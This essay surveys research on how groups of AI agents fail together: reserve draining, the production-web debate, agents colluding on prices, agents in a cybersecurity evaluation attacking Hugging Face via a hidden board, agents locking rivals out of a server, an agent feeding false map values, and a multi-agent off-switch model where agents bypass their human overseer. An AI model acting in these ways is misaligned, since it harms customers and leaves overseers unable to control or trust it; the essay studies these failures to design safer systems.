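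The loss was avoidable. The researchers calculated what a planner would do to get the best service for all four households, and the planner kept the reserve healthy in every condition. They also calculated what purely selfish agents would do. These agents kept the reserve healthy when they valued the next round's service at 95 percent of the current round's, but at 90 percent they drained it about as badly as the language models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and a reward that counts an agent's effect on others may not be enough to prevent the loss if the agent still gives too little weight to the future.

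In the scarcest condition, more reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46 to 10 percent but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok.

It is doubtful that these agents were individually sound. Their goal covered the whole run, but they undermined it by taking too much early on. The researchers note that poor planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve renews itself, or a failure to coordinate could each cause this. Testing one agent alone with a reserve a quarter of the size would help separate these explanations. If the agent drained that too, its own planning would be at least partly at fault.

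## Whether better individual agents prevent collective failure

Agents with better judgement might have saved the households' energy reserve, and might prevent many other failures that look collective. Some AI safety researchers go further and argue that a capable agent that truly served its owner would foresee the harm its group was about to do and change course. On this view, every collective failure reveals a fault in at least one agent.

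### The argument over automated companies

The objection developed in 2021, in replies to an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch on multipolar failure, meaning catastrophe without any single dominant AI. Critch imagined a "production web" of fully automated companies that trade mainly with one another. Competition rewards the companies that produce fastest. The web gradually stops serving people and eventually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

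Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, replied that these systems were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they didn't pursue their owners' goals. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't tell the board where the company was heading. Carl Shulman added that AI advisers would warn governments too, and that the few most powerful states could agree to stop the race.

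Christiano also doubted that decent behaviour would be much of a competitive disadvantage. Suppose most investors reinvest 99 percent of their income, while one reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on things people value. Christiano estimated that this investor's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a loss of only about a third. Critch replied that advantages too small to alarm a regulator can still add up.

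Critch's main answer was that alignment comes in degrees, and that values very close to 1 shouldn't be treated as 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. In Critch's version of the story, the automated chief executive at first checks its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells it to make fewer. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board insists. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the checks, but the boards never reach an agreement.

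Christiano was not persuaded, and considered a system that keeps its owner content with each decision while drifting away from what the owner wants a standard example of misalignment. But Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. The objection therefore holds only if agents have good aims, foresee what the group will do and can reach agreements with strangers. An individually sound agent may have good aims but lack the other two abilities.

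### What a well-meaning agent may be unable to do

Sometimes an agent can't see the harm it contributes to. A car on adaptive cruise control has no sensor that shows traffic stopping far behind it. A more intelligent agent would still lack that information, but it could partly make up for this by reasoning. For example, before sending a job queue constant requests, an agent could consider what would happen if many copies of itself did the same.

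An agent can also misjudge a danger it can see. One participant in the debate described military AI systems that sincerely advise their governments to make hair-trigger threats because they overrate their own skill at bargaining in a crisis. Shulman found it implausible that governments would hand such decisions to systems that forecast so badly. That may be right, but it depends on the systems' competence and the governments' judgement, which good aims don't guarantee.

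In other cases the agent sees the harm but can't stop it alone. As the voltage rose across Spain, a single generator that stayed connected would have risked damage, probably without saving the grid. A chief executive that kept its checks while its rivals dropped theirs would lose business, and the race would continue. The agent can still warn the others and propose a deal, but only if it has a way to reach them, they believe it and there is enough time. The trading programs in the flash crash had only seconds. A single better agent may be enough to stop some failures, such as a deadlock, which one philosopher can end by putting down a fork.

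The hardest case for the objection is an agent that could stop the harm only by taking a drastic step that nobody authorised. Any of the agents fighting over Anthropic's server could have tried to end the fight by locking the others out, and some did. An agent that acts this way on its own judgement is dangerous whenever that judgement is wrong, so developers have good reason to train agents not to. If the agent reports the problem instead and nobody responds in time, the group still fails. The fault then lies with the people who set up the group without a working way to stop it.

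### How many failures are ordinary errors

Many groups of language-model agents fail for much simpler reasons. In 2025, Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues at Berkeley studied records of failed runs and sorted the errors into three main categories. A little over 40 percent were problems of specification and system design, such as an agent that ignored its role or didn't know when to stop. A little over 20 percent were checking failures, such as accepting work without testing it properly. The rest arose between agents, for example when one withheld information or ignored what another had said.

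More than 60 percent of the errors therefore fall into categories that also apply to single agents. This supports the objection, since better models should misread fewer instructions and skip fewer tests. But an agent working alone may not have made the same errors. For example, a reviewer that approves another agent's work without checking it properly is failing at a job that exists only in a group. Cemri and colleagues also tried clearer roles and better orchestration, and concluded that the failures needed more complex solutions.

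### Eighty agents build a game

Newer models can avoid some of these errors without learning to work together. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on groups of up to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Each group ran on one of five Claude models.

An agent changes the shared code by opening a *pull request*, a proposed change that takes effect when somebody merges it into the main version. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the agents merged. It also measured *code sharing*, which is high when an agent mostly works on files that others largely wrote.

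| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few in large groups | Agents worked on the same files, and their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little; agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but most were never merged. Both models merged a larger share in groups of ten. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflict by hardly collaborating, which works only when the job divides neatly into separate files. Looking only at merged changes would not have revealed the difference between these two models and Sonnet 5.

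Anthropic also tried a prompt that assigned roles, such as programming or play-testing, and another that made one agent chief executive. Neither made much difference. The Sonnet 5 agents worked together more smoothly, but all the games, including theirs, were poor, with confusing interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players.

Better agents clearly help when they depend less on one another. In another of Anthropic's tests, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. If one agent misses a flaw in this task, the flaws that others find still count. A group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, and one running on Opus 4.8 found 41.

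Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from greater intelligence or individual alignment. That is too strong if it means that neither helps, because Mythos 5 reached the most truces in the migration experiment and did best on the hidden-profile tasks. But more capable agents don't reliably coordinate better. Johnson's more sophisticated agents overloaded a scarce resource more often than simple ones, and a prompt that fixed the order for taking forks removed deadlock without changing the model.

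### Organisations that forget what one agent would consider

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the objection directly by giving the same model the same tasks alone and as a team. In each of the 12 tasks, business goals conflicted with ethical ones.

Ten tasks asked a consultancy for a business plan. The researchers based them on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised, such as discriminatory lending by a bank that wanted to grow. In one of the other two tasks, a software team built a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation. In the other, the team built a system that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the system could save money by missing cases.

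Another language model graded the business plans, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The software had measurable results, such as the share of sepsis cases it missed. All scores ran from 0 to 1. The table gives the organisation's average score minus the single agent's:

| Setting | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
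|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, organisations were better at business and worse at ethics than single agents in every setting. Single agents refused more consultancy tasks, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but about 78 percent of the ethics gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters, who judged 74 of the plans without knowing where they came from, also found the organisations' plans less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, against 0.72 for the single agents' plans.

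The records suggest how this happened. A manager split the job into narrow parts, and agents that worked only on financial projections or web searches didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. A single agent working on the whole problem did consider them. Some consultancy agents raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. A second agent, which had built a more balanced method, approved the proposal without pointing out the conflict.

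The Opus 4.5 results are good evidence for the objection. In two of the three settings, the newer model nearly closed the ethics gap by improving organisations' scores, while single agents' scores barely moved. It also removed most of the organisations' business advantage, so they became more like a careful single agent. In the news task, the newer model made single agents and organisations more ethical by the same amount, so the gap stayed as wide as before. Shen and colleagues found a similarly large gap with Sonnet 4 but no consistent one with two GPT models.

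The researchers sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and various structures, and the ethics gap didn't depend strongly on size or structure. Role prompts also made little difference in the game task.

Whether these agents were individually sound depends on whether they are judged on the whole task or on a part of it. An Opus 4.1 agent behaved fairly well when it was given the whole task, but when it was given only a small part, it neglected constraints that nobody had repeated. Testing the model on the narrow subtasks that managers hand out might reveal this weakness, which tests on whole tasks would miss. A more careful agent would ask what its projections were for, and Opus 4.5 may have done more of this.

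### Harm without a harmful aim

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which no agent had instructions to harm the group, but the incentives often rewarded doing so. In one experiment, three agents had five rounds to divide three steps of a project among themselves. Each agent could claim one step, and the project failed if any step was left unclaimed. The prompt described the agents as reward-seeking but also told them to consider the interest of the system.

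Three of six runs failed without a clear warning about failure, and one of six failed with it. When the researchers kept the warning but made one or two steps very poorly paid, five of six runs failed because agents put off taking those steps, hoping another agent would. These agents had enough information to foresee the harm, and each could have helped prevent it by giving up little. Agents that cared more about the project would probably have succeeded, so this experiment supports the objection.

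Another experiment had three sellers set prices for identical goods over ten rounds. The sellers could exchange messages, and no prompt mentioned colluding. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none when the prompt advised the sellers to think long-term, and in three when it also gave them a patient, reward-seeking personality. With so few runs, the difference between the first two results may be chance. Anthropic's agents colluded more readily. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and without one they matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. In these cases an agent can serve its owner well and still harm customers, so aligning agents better with their owners wouldn't prevent the collusion.

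A third experiment shows that the definition of harm matters too. Three agents needed ten hours each on a processor that was cheap for only 20 hours. An agent that had finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue, and when this was free, two agents tended to help each other finish while the third failed. Huang and colleagues count this as monopolisation. But each job had a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour one, so in the original order the three first stages would have used 18 of the cheap hours, and no agent could have afforded to finish. The alliance was unfair to the third agent, but it allowed two jobs to finish, which was the most that 20 cheap hours could cover.

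One result was plainly the fault of an individual agent. An agent that relayed map information to a partner reported false values in all eight runs, and on average 56 percent of its reports were wrong. Its instructions put the team's score ahead of its own and did not tell it to lie.

### Agents that accept correction in a group that doesn't

An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts human correction, including being switched off. Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of corrigible agents may not be corrigible, because safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. In Anderson's leading example, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. But, as Anderson notes, an agent probably found the others'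 hidden message board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat. This weakens the example, because although the group may have made these agents worse, they weren't sound to begin with.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives an argument that doesn't depend on any member being faulty. It extends a 2017 model in which an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human who knows the action's true value to decide. An agent that is unsure whether its action is good has a reason to wait, because the human can block a bad one.

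An earlier version of Agrawal and colleagues' paper has an example in which two countries' AI systems detect the same cyberthreat. If the other system is off, waiting for approval is worth 5 and acting without it is worth 4, so each system is corrigible alone. If the other system acts, acting is worth 3 and waiting is worth 2. Each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, and in either case neither gains by changing its choice alone. If each system expects the other to act, both can therefore bypass their overseers and end up with the worse of these two outcomes.

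In the final version, even shared goals aren't enough. Two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and both want the firm to profit. Each expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40 to 60 between them. The human manager knows the true profits but makes mistakes, approving a campaign worth 1 only about 73 percent of the time. The agents expect these results:

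| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 expects | Agent 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Acts | Waits | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Acts | Acts | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Waits | Acts | −0.18 | 0.39 |

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 does slightly better by acting, because waiting would let the manager run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects would lose money. Agent 2 then does better by acting too. After that, neither would do better by switching back on its own, although both expect a lower payoff than if they had both waited.

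The reason lies in a rule that Agrawal and colleagues prove for beliefs that follow a bell curve. An agent prefers to wait only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

Here μ is the gain the agent expects from acting, σ is its uncertainty about that gain, and β, which is 1 in this example, measures how error-prone the human is. Alone, agent 1 expects a gain of 0.48, just within its limit of 0.5. Once agent 2 acts, agent 1 expects its own campaign to add 0.384, but its uncertainty is smaller because the campaigns share a budget, so the limit falls to 0.16. Its expected gain is now well above that limit, so it doesn't wait. The result doesn't depend on agent 1 starting so close to the limit. By the same formula, both agents acting is a stable outcome whenever each expects its own campaign to gain between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other's to lose the same amount.

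If the total profit were just the sum of the two campaigns' profits, corrigibility would carry over to the group, however many agents there were. Agent 2's choice would change agent 1's total by the same amount whatever agent 1 did, so it couldn't affect agent 1's decision. But even a small deviation from that sum can stop corrigibility from carrying over. If running both campaigns brought an extra profit of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would in effect expect 0.55, which is over the limit.

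A manager who never made mistakes would also remove the problem in this model, because extra options could then only help. Agents that waited whether or not they expected waiting to help would remove it too. But the original model was attractive because an agent's own uncertainty was enough to make it defer, without a separate rule of obedience. With several agents, that is no longer guaranteed.

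## Specifying goals and rules for the collective

The two advertising agents in the off-switch example shared the goal of making the firm profitable, yet each could give the other a reason to bypass the manager. Giving every agent the group's goal removes conflicts of interest, but it doesn't specify how the agents should pursue that goal together.

An agent may be unable to see its own effect on the group. Suppose that 100 agents learn by trial and error from one shared score, to which each adds 0 or 1 point per round. If the other 99 choose at random, the score varies by about five points from round to round. An agent that switches from 0 to 1 raises the score by one point, so it would need to try each action about 200 times to notice the difference with reasonable confidence.

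Agents can also choose incompatible ways to serve the same goal, as when drivers pull to different sides to let an ambulance through. In Anthropic's game-building test, the older models often made conflicting changes to the shared code.

### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, describe a reward that makes an agent's own effect visible:

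D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z is the record of what all the agents do, G is the group's score, and "z without i" is the same record with agent i's part set to zero. Wolpert and Tumer call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never lived. It is now usually called the *difference reward*.

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in the agent's behaviour changes D_i and G by the same amount. The agent therefore can't gain by harming the group. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls such a reward "factored". The subtraction also removes much of the variation that other agents cause. In the example with 100 agents, D_i is 0 or 1, so each agent sees its effect at once. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a variant that compares an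 agent's action with its average action. This variant is even easier to learn from but harder to calculate.

Suppose that the users of a radio channel interfere with one another. With n users, each gets 10 − n units of data through, so the total is n(10 − n). Each user's difference reward is

n(10 − n) − (n − 1)(11 − n) = 11 − 2n

| Users (n) | Each user's data | Total | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
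| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | −1 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | −7 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −9 |

Users who care only about their own data join as long as they get something through, so nine join. The ninth sends one unit but reduces what each of the other eight sends by one unit, and together the nine send only 9 units. With the difference reward, the fifth user still gains by joining but a sixth would lose, so five join and send 25 units in total, the most the channel can carry.

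This works if users decide one at a time. If nine identical agents are using the channel and all respond to a reward of −7 at the same moment, they all leave. The reward for using the empty channel is then 9, so they all return. The reward also doesn't determine which five agents should use the channel, so the group still needs a way to break the symmetry.

Difference rewards also work poorly when agents back each other up. If two agents watch the same alarm and one would be enough, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both have a difference reward of zero. Neither has a reason to stay, even though the group needs one of them.

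To calculate the reward for the channel, a designer must know the number of users and how the total depends on that number. In general, the designer needs a full record of what the agents did, a list of everything an agent's action affected, and the formula for G. The designer doesn't need to predict how the others would have behaved without the agent, because the calculation only deletes entries from the record. But if G leaves out something important, every agent's reward leaves it out too.

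Wolpert and Tumer tested the method on network routing, where selfish choices can make a new link harmful, an effect called *Braess's paradox*. In their example, six travellers split evenly between two routes, and each has a travel cost of 83. A new link then lets one traveller reduce that cost to 81 by switching, which raises the other five travellers' combined cost by 28. By the time nobody can gain by switching, each traveller's cost has risen to 92. A difference reward would include the increase of 28, so the first traveller would have no reason to switch.

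In simulated networks, routers that always chose the lowest-cost path for their own traffic produced costs up to 32 percent higher than routers that learned from a difference reward, which measures each router's contribution to the performance of the whole network. The learning routers had less information and only a rough estimate of what their decisions affected, but they almost always avoided Braess's paradox, in which adding links to a network worsens its overall performance.

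### Working backwards from the result

A designer can also start with the wanted group result and derive local rules that produce it. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, did this for small climbing robots that build with foam bricks. The robots don't plan together. They coordinate through what they find already built, as termites do, which biologists call *stigmergy*. The method has five steps:

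1. A user specifies where the finished structure should have bricks.
2. Before building starts, a program called a compiler converts the design into a flat map. The map shows the final height of each stack of bricks and a one-way direction of travel between neighbouring stacks.
3. Every robot receives the map and runs the same program. It picks up a brick, climbs on at a marked entry point and follows the directions.
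4. At each unfinished stack, the robot checks the neighbours. It may add a brick only if every stack just before this one on the map is higher or finished, and every stack just after it is equally high. The robot ignores a stack just after this one if the finished design has a cliff between the two.
5. The robot moves forward one stack and places its brick on the one it has just left.

The checks prevent robots from building a step too high to climb or a gap too narrow to fill. A robot that added bricks wherever the design allowed could easily make the rest of the structure impossible to build.

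Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots following these rules will finish the structure. The main argument is similar to the one for numbering the philosophers' forks. If a stack has to wait, it waits for a neighbouring stack, and two neighbours can never wait for each other. Since the map contains no loops, any chain of waiting stacks must end at one where a robot can add a brick.

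The proof doesn't cover hardware faults. In one test, a robot built a three-brick staircase ten times in four hours, and six errors required someone to put the robot back on the ground and reset it. These errors included a dusty sensor, an unreported low battery and a fall from the structure. Werfel and colleagues note that a larger system would need robots that can handle breakdowns and misaligned bricks.

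Honeybees provided the model for a second method, in Reina, Valentini and colleagues (2015), *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*. It starts from the equations for a swarm choosing a nest, with their rates of discovery, abandonment, recruitment and inhibition. The designer picks rates that lead the group to the best option, then converts each rate into a probability for individual agents:

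probability per step = rate × length of a step

In one of the paper's examples, agents never abandon an option without a stop signal, and inhibition has a fixed rate of 1. An option of quality v has a discovery rate of kv and a recruitment rate of hv. Agreement on the worse option B is stable only if A's discovery rate is lower than B's discovery and recruitment rates combined. The designers wanted to rule this out whenever B was at least 15 percent worse than A, which requires

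k > h × 0.85 / 0.15

With h = 0.1, k must be above about 0.57, and it was set to 0.6. An option of quality 0.9 then has a discovery rate of 0.54. Agents update every 0.2 seconds, so an uncommitted agent has about an 11 percent chance of discovering this option at each step.

In simulations, groups chose the better option at least 90 percent of the time when the difference between the options was large enough, except in groups of ten agents, where chance had too much influence. The equations also assume that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. When Reina and colleagues simulated agents moving through space, they had to make the agents return regularly to a common area and interact only there.

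### What a proof can cover, and what it costs

The builders' rules guarantee the result in every run, while the honeybee method makes a good result likely. *Formal verification* aims for the stronger guarantee by proving that a mathematical model of the system has a stated property. The property may be that something bad never happens, such as two robots placing bricks in conflicting positions, or that something good eventually happens, such as the structure getting finished. A group needs both kinds of property, because agents that never move avoid collisions but also never finish the task.

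The direct way to verify a group is to have a computer check every state it can reach. If each agent can be in one of six states, ten agents have 6^10, or about 60 million, combinations, and twenty have about 3.7 quadrillion. If the agents are interchangeable and only the number in each state matters, twenty agents have just 53,130 combinations. But counting this way discards which agents are next to each other, and that information is needed to detect a circle of waiting philosophers.

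Werfel and colleagues avoided this growth because their proof depends only on a stack and its neighbours, so it holds for any number of robots. However, their compiler's search time grows exponentially with the number of stacks in the worst case, though typical designs take much less time. Later work has reduced the computation needed for related building problems. *Reaching New Heights in Multi-Agent Collective Construction* (2024) mentions a compiler that can handle thousands of columns. *Pinch-Free Orientations of Polyomino Grid Graphs* (2026) gives a method for finding a building order for any connected flat shape in time proportional to its size.

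Nobody can write out a language model's policy in a form that allows this kind of proof, but designers can verify the software around the agents. If a program hands out forks only in numerical order, the agents can't form a circle of waiting, whatever the model outputs. They could still refuse to eat, so the software can guarantee that they won't deadlock, but not that they'll make progress.

### Getting what the specification rewards

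A proof or a reward is only as good as the property it describes. In the second dining-philosophers study by Hasan and BusiReddyGari, which covered 630 episodes, the reward for an episode was

1.0 × no deadlock + 0.5 × meals − 0.3 × unevenness − 0.1 × idling

The first term is 1 if the episode ends without a deadlock and 0 otherwise. Meals are measured against a maximum of one per philosopher per round. Unevenness is the variance of the philosophers' meal counts, and idling is the share of actions spent thinking. The results for five philosophers over five rounds show the problem:

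| Model | Mean reward | Deadlock | Meals per episode | Net effect of meals on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.866 | 10% | 2.6 | −0.011 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.848 | 10% | 1.9 | −0.023 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.827 | 17% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.676 | 30% | 2.2 | −0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.454 | 53% | 1.4 | −0.002 |

Mistral's agents never ate, but Mistral scored higher than two models whose agents did. Another model's output contained no actions the software could read, so its agents did nothing. The model still received a perfect 1.0 in all nine conditions of a smaller experiment.

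The last column, calculated from the reported averages, shows that the reward discouraged eating. When one of five philosophers eats a single meal, the group gains 0.02 for the meal but loses 0.048 because the others have eaten nothing. If nobody eats twice, the group earns more than it would by eating nothing only when at least four of the five have a meal. The fairness penalty was meant to make the agents share, but in such short episodes it made eating nothing the safer choice.

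Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained a model, Qwen3-14B, with this reward. After training, its agents ate 0.2 meals per episode instead of 0.5 and deadlocked slightly more often. This was a single training run with no other reward for comparison, so it doesn't prove that the reward caused these changes. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest giving the deadlock bonus only when somebody has eaten, but they haven't tested this.

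In Anthropic's pricing game, the agents pursued the goal they were given, but that goal didn't account for customers' interests. Three to eight sellers offered identical goods bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. They colluded through a private channel, where one agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". They also colluded without one, by matching prices to the penny on a public board.

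A public board is enough to keep prices high because it lets sellers respond to any price cut. Suppose four sellers with costs of $10 all charge $15 and share 100 buyers a round, so each earns a profit of $125. A seller that undercuts by a cent earns $499 once, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, it earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the price at $15 earns $500 over four rounds, so a patient seller does better by not undercutting.

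Closing the private channel therefore doesn't remove the incentive. A difference reward could make things worse if G were the sellers' combined profit, because it would reward each agent for keeping prices high. To avoid this, G would have to count the buyers' losses as well.

### Rules and penalties outside the agents

Designers can change the consequences of agents' actions rather than what the agents want. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose placing the rules, monitoring and penalties outside the agents. A public file lists the statuses an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another. One program checks the agents' visible behaviour for violations, and another applies the listed penalties and logs them.

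For this to work, breaking a rule must cost more than it gains. If detection is uncertain, the condition is

p × S ≥ gain from breaking the rule

where p is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty and S is the size of the penalty. If colluding brings an extra $100 and leads to a penalty one time in four, the penalty must be at least $400.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, tested the idea in a market with two firms and two products. Language models decided how much each firm produced. Without talking to each other, such firms often divide the market, with each specialising in the product it makes more cheaply. The researchers compared no rules, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and a system of warnings, fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and suspensions. They ran 90 markets under each condition,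 using three models alone and in pairs:

| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

Collusion fell for all six combinations of models. The written ban made no reliable difference, and with GPT-5 Mini, collusion was higher on average with the ban than without it. The models were small or fast versions, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so stronger ones might follow a written ban more often.

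The results don't show how much of the improvement was real competition. The system penalised firms based on market concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same kinds of measure to score collusion. Firms under the system also received a notice each round advising them to "diversify across commodities". A firm that followed this advice would look less collusive even if customers gained little. Profits fell, but fines alone would reduce profits. Testing the notices without fines and measuring what customers paid would help settle the question.

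Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that two firms are a narrow test and that agents may learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds. Their system also issued 427 fines in 90 markets, so the threat of penalties often failed to deter the firms.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that institutions are easier to check than agents because the rules need checking only once, while the number of pairs of agents that might interact badly grows with the square of the group's size. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs. Both parts of this comparison are doubtful. Checking pairs would miss the failure in the routing example, where any two of the three networks would settle if the third were absent. Checking the rules requires knowing the most an agent could gain by breaking them, which can depend on how many other agents there are and what they do.

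They also concede that their approach moves the alignment problem from designing agents to designing institutions. Their approach suits collusion and conflict better than miscoordination, for which they recommend shared standards. Fining philosophers for holding forks doesn't help if none of them knows who should put one down. To prevent miscoordination, designers need rules that settle who does what, such as rules for ordering forks, ranking routes or adjusting sending rates.

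### What to tell a language-model agent

Most people who deploy agents can't change the model's training, but they can write its instructions. The few relevant experiments suggest that specific procedures help more than general aims. Telling agents in the dining philosophers problem which fork to take first eliminated deadlock. But the written ban on collusion and the assigned roles in Anthropic's game-building test made little difference, and agents drained the shared energy reserve despite a warning. These experiments used different models and tasks, so the pattern is tentative.

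Five items seem worth including in the instructions of any agent that shares a system with others. The examples are for the agents that Anthropic told to rewrite the same program in different languages. None of these experiments tested all five items together.

| Item | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents | "Other agents may be working on this server for the same company." | Untested on its own. Philosophers who knew about one another still deadlocked. |
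| Resource limits | "Check the job queue at most once a minute." | Untested in this form. A general warning didn't save the energy reserve. |
| Precedence | "If another task needs a different language, the maintenance team's request comes first." | Tested only for simpler conflicts, such as the order of taking forks. |
| Stopping condition | "Stop if someone replaces your version twice." | Untested. It would address loops such as the one between Ash and Flux. |
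| Whom to ask | "Report the conflict to the server's owner and wait for an answer." | Untested as an instruction. Some agents asked for a person without one. |

The items depend on one another. If all three agents stop after losing their work twice, the fight ends, but the server keeps whichever version was installed last. Somebody still has to choose the language, so the stopping condition needs a named person who will answer. The people who start the agents may not know about each other either, just as the agents didn't at first. The server's owner can therefore keep the shared limits and the order of precedence in a file on the server that every agent must read before changing anything.

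## Monitoring the group rather than its members

A shared file of rules helps only if somebody notices when agents that follow it still get stuck. The agents' own logs may not show this. Suppose three language-model agents, a coder, a reviewer and a tester, are preparing a program for release. The coder has asked for comments and is waiting for them, as instructed. The reviewer wants to see test results before commenting, and the tester wants the coder's final version before testing. The program will never be released, even though every log entry is correct.

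The failure lies in how the entries fit together, and each log holds only one agent's part. A monitor therefore has to measure something about the group, and what it should measure depends on the mechanism:

| Mechanism | What one agent's log shows | What to measure in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Circular milling | Following a fresh trail | Rotation around the group's centre |
| Deadlock | A valid request, then waiting | Closed circles of agents waiting for one another |
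| Overload | Requests, repeated when no answer comes | Completed work divided by attempted work |
| Livelock | A steady series of finished tasks | Repeated returns to the same states while nothing else changes |
| Copying | A sensible choice, given what others chose | Similarity of choices, compared with agents that choose alone |

Couzin, Krause and colleagues, whose simulated animals circled an empty centre, measured rotation as

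m = (1/N) |Σ r_i × v_i|

N is the number of animals. For each animal i, r_i is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the group's centre to the animal, and v_i is an arrow of length 1 in its direction of movement. On flat ground, the product r_i × v_i is 1 for an animal circling anticlockwise, −1 for one circling clockwise, and 0 for one moving straight towards or away from the centre. The measure is 1 when all the animals circle the same way. It is near 0 both in a loose swarm and in a group travelling together in one direction.

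This measure works best for round mills. On a rectangular loop ten times as long as it is wide, evenly spaced ants score only about 0.36, because most ants on the long sides walk almost directly towards or away from the centre. Beebe's column, which ran down to a river and back, might have scored low too. Counting how often the same ants pass the same spot would be more reliable for long, narrow loops.

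How busy a system is can be a misleading measure of overload. In the earlier retry example, the service is 70 percent busy when it answers every request in time, and 100 percent busy after the large burst, when it answers none in time. The measured share of attempts that succeed falls from 1 to 0, but only if the monitor counts late answers as failures.

Similarity among agents is a sign of copying only when it exceeds the similarity among isolated agents. When 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same branch name, two agents picked at random had at least a 35 percent chance of matching. But these agents had started at the same moment on the same model, so they probably hadn't copied one another.

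### Finding a circle of waiting agents

The coder, the reviewer and the tester each know whom they are waiting for, but none of them can see that they are waiting in a circle. *Keeping CALM* (2019) explains that the same problem occurs in databases spread over several machines, because each machine has only some of the links between waiting tasks. The machines can exchange copies of their links until one of them has enough to detect a circle.

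Chandy, Misra and Haas (1983) published a method that needs less sharing. A waiting agent sends out a *probe*, a short message with three names: the agent that started the search, the agent sending the probe, and the agent receiving it. Here the coder starts:

1. The coder is waiting for the reviewer, so it sends the probe (coder, coder, reviewer).
2. The reviewer is itself waiting and hasn't answered the coder. It notes that the coder depends on it and sends (coder, reviewer, tester).
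3. The tester is also waiting and hasn't answered the reviewer. It sends (coder, tester, coder).
4. The coder receives a probe that it started itself. The waiting forms a circle, so the three agents are deadlocked.

If the tester had been working rather than waiting, it would have discarded the probe, and the search would have ended without an alarm. According to course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, an agent also ignores a probe if it has already noted that the starting agent depends on it, which stops probes from circulating forever. A release manager waiting for the coder would never get its own probe back, because it is waiting on the circle but isn't part of it, so one of the three agents in the circle has to raise the alarm.

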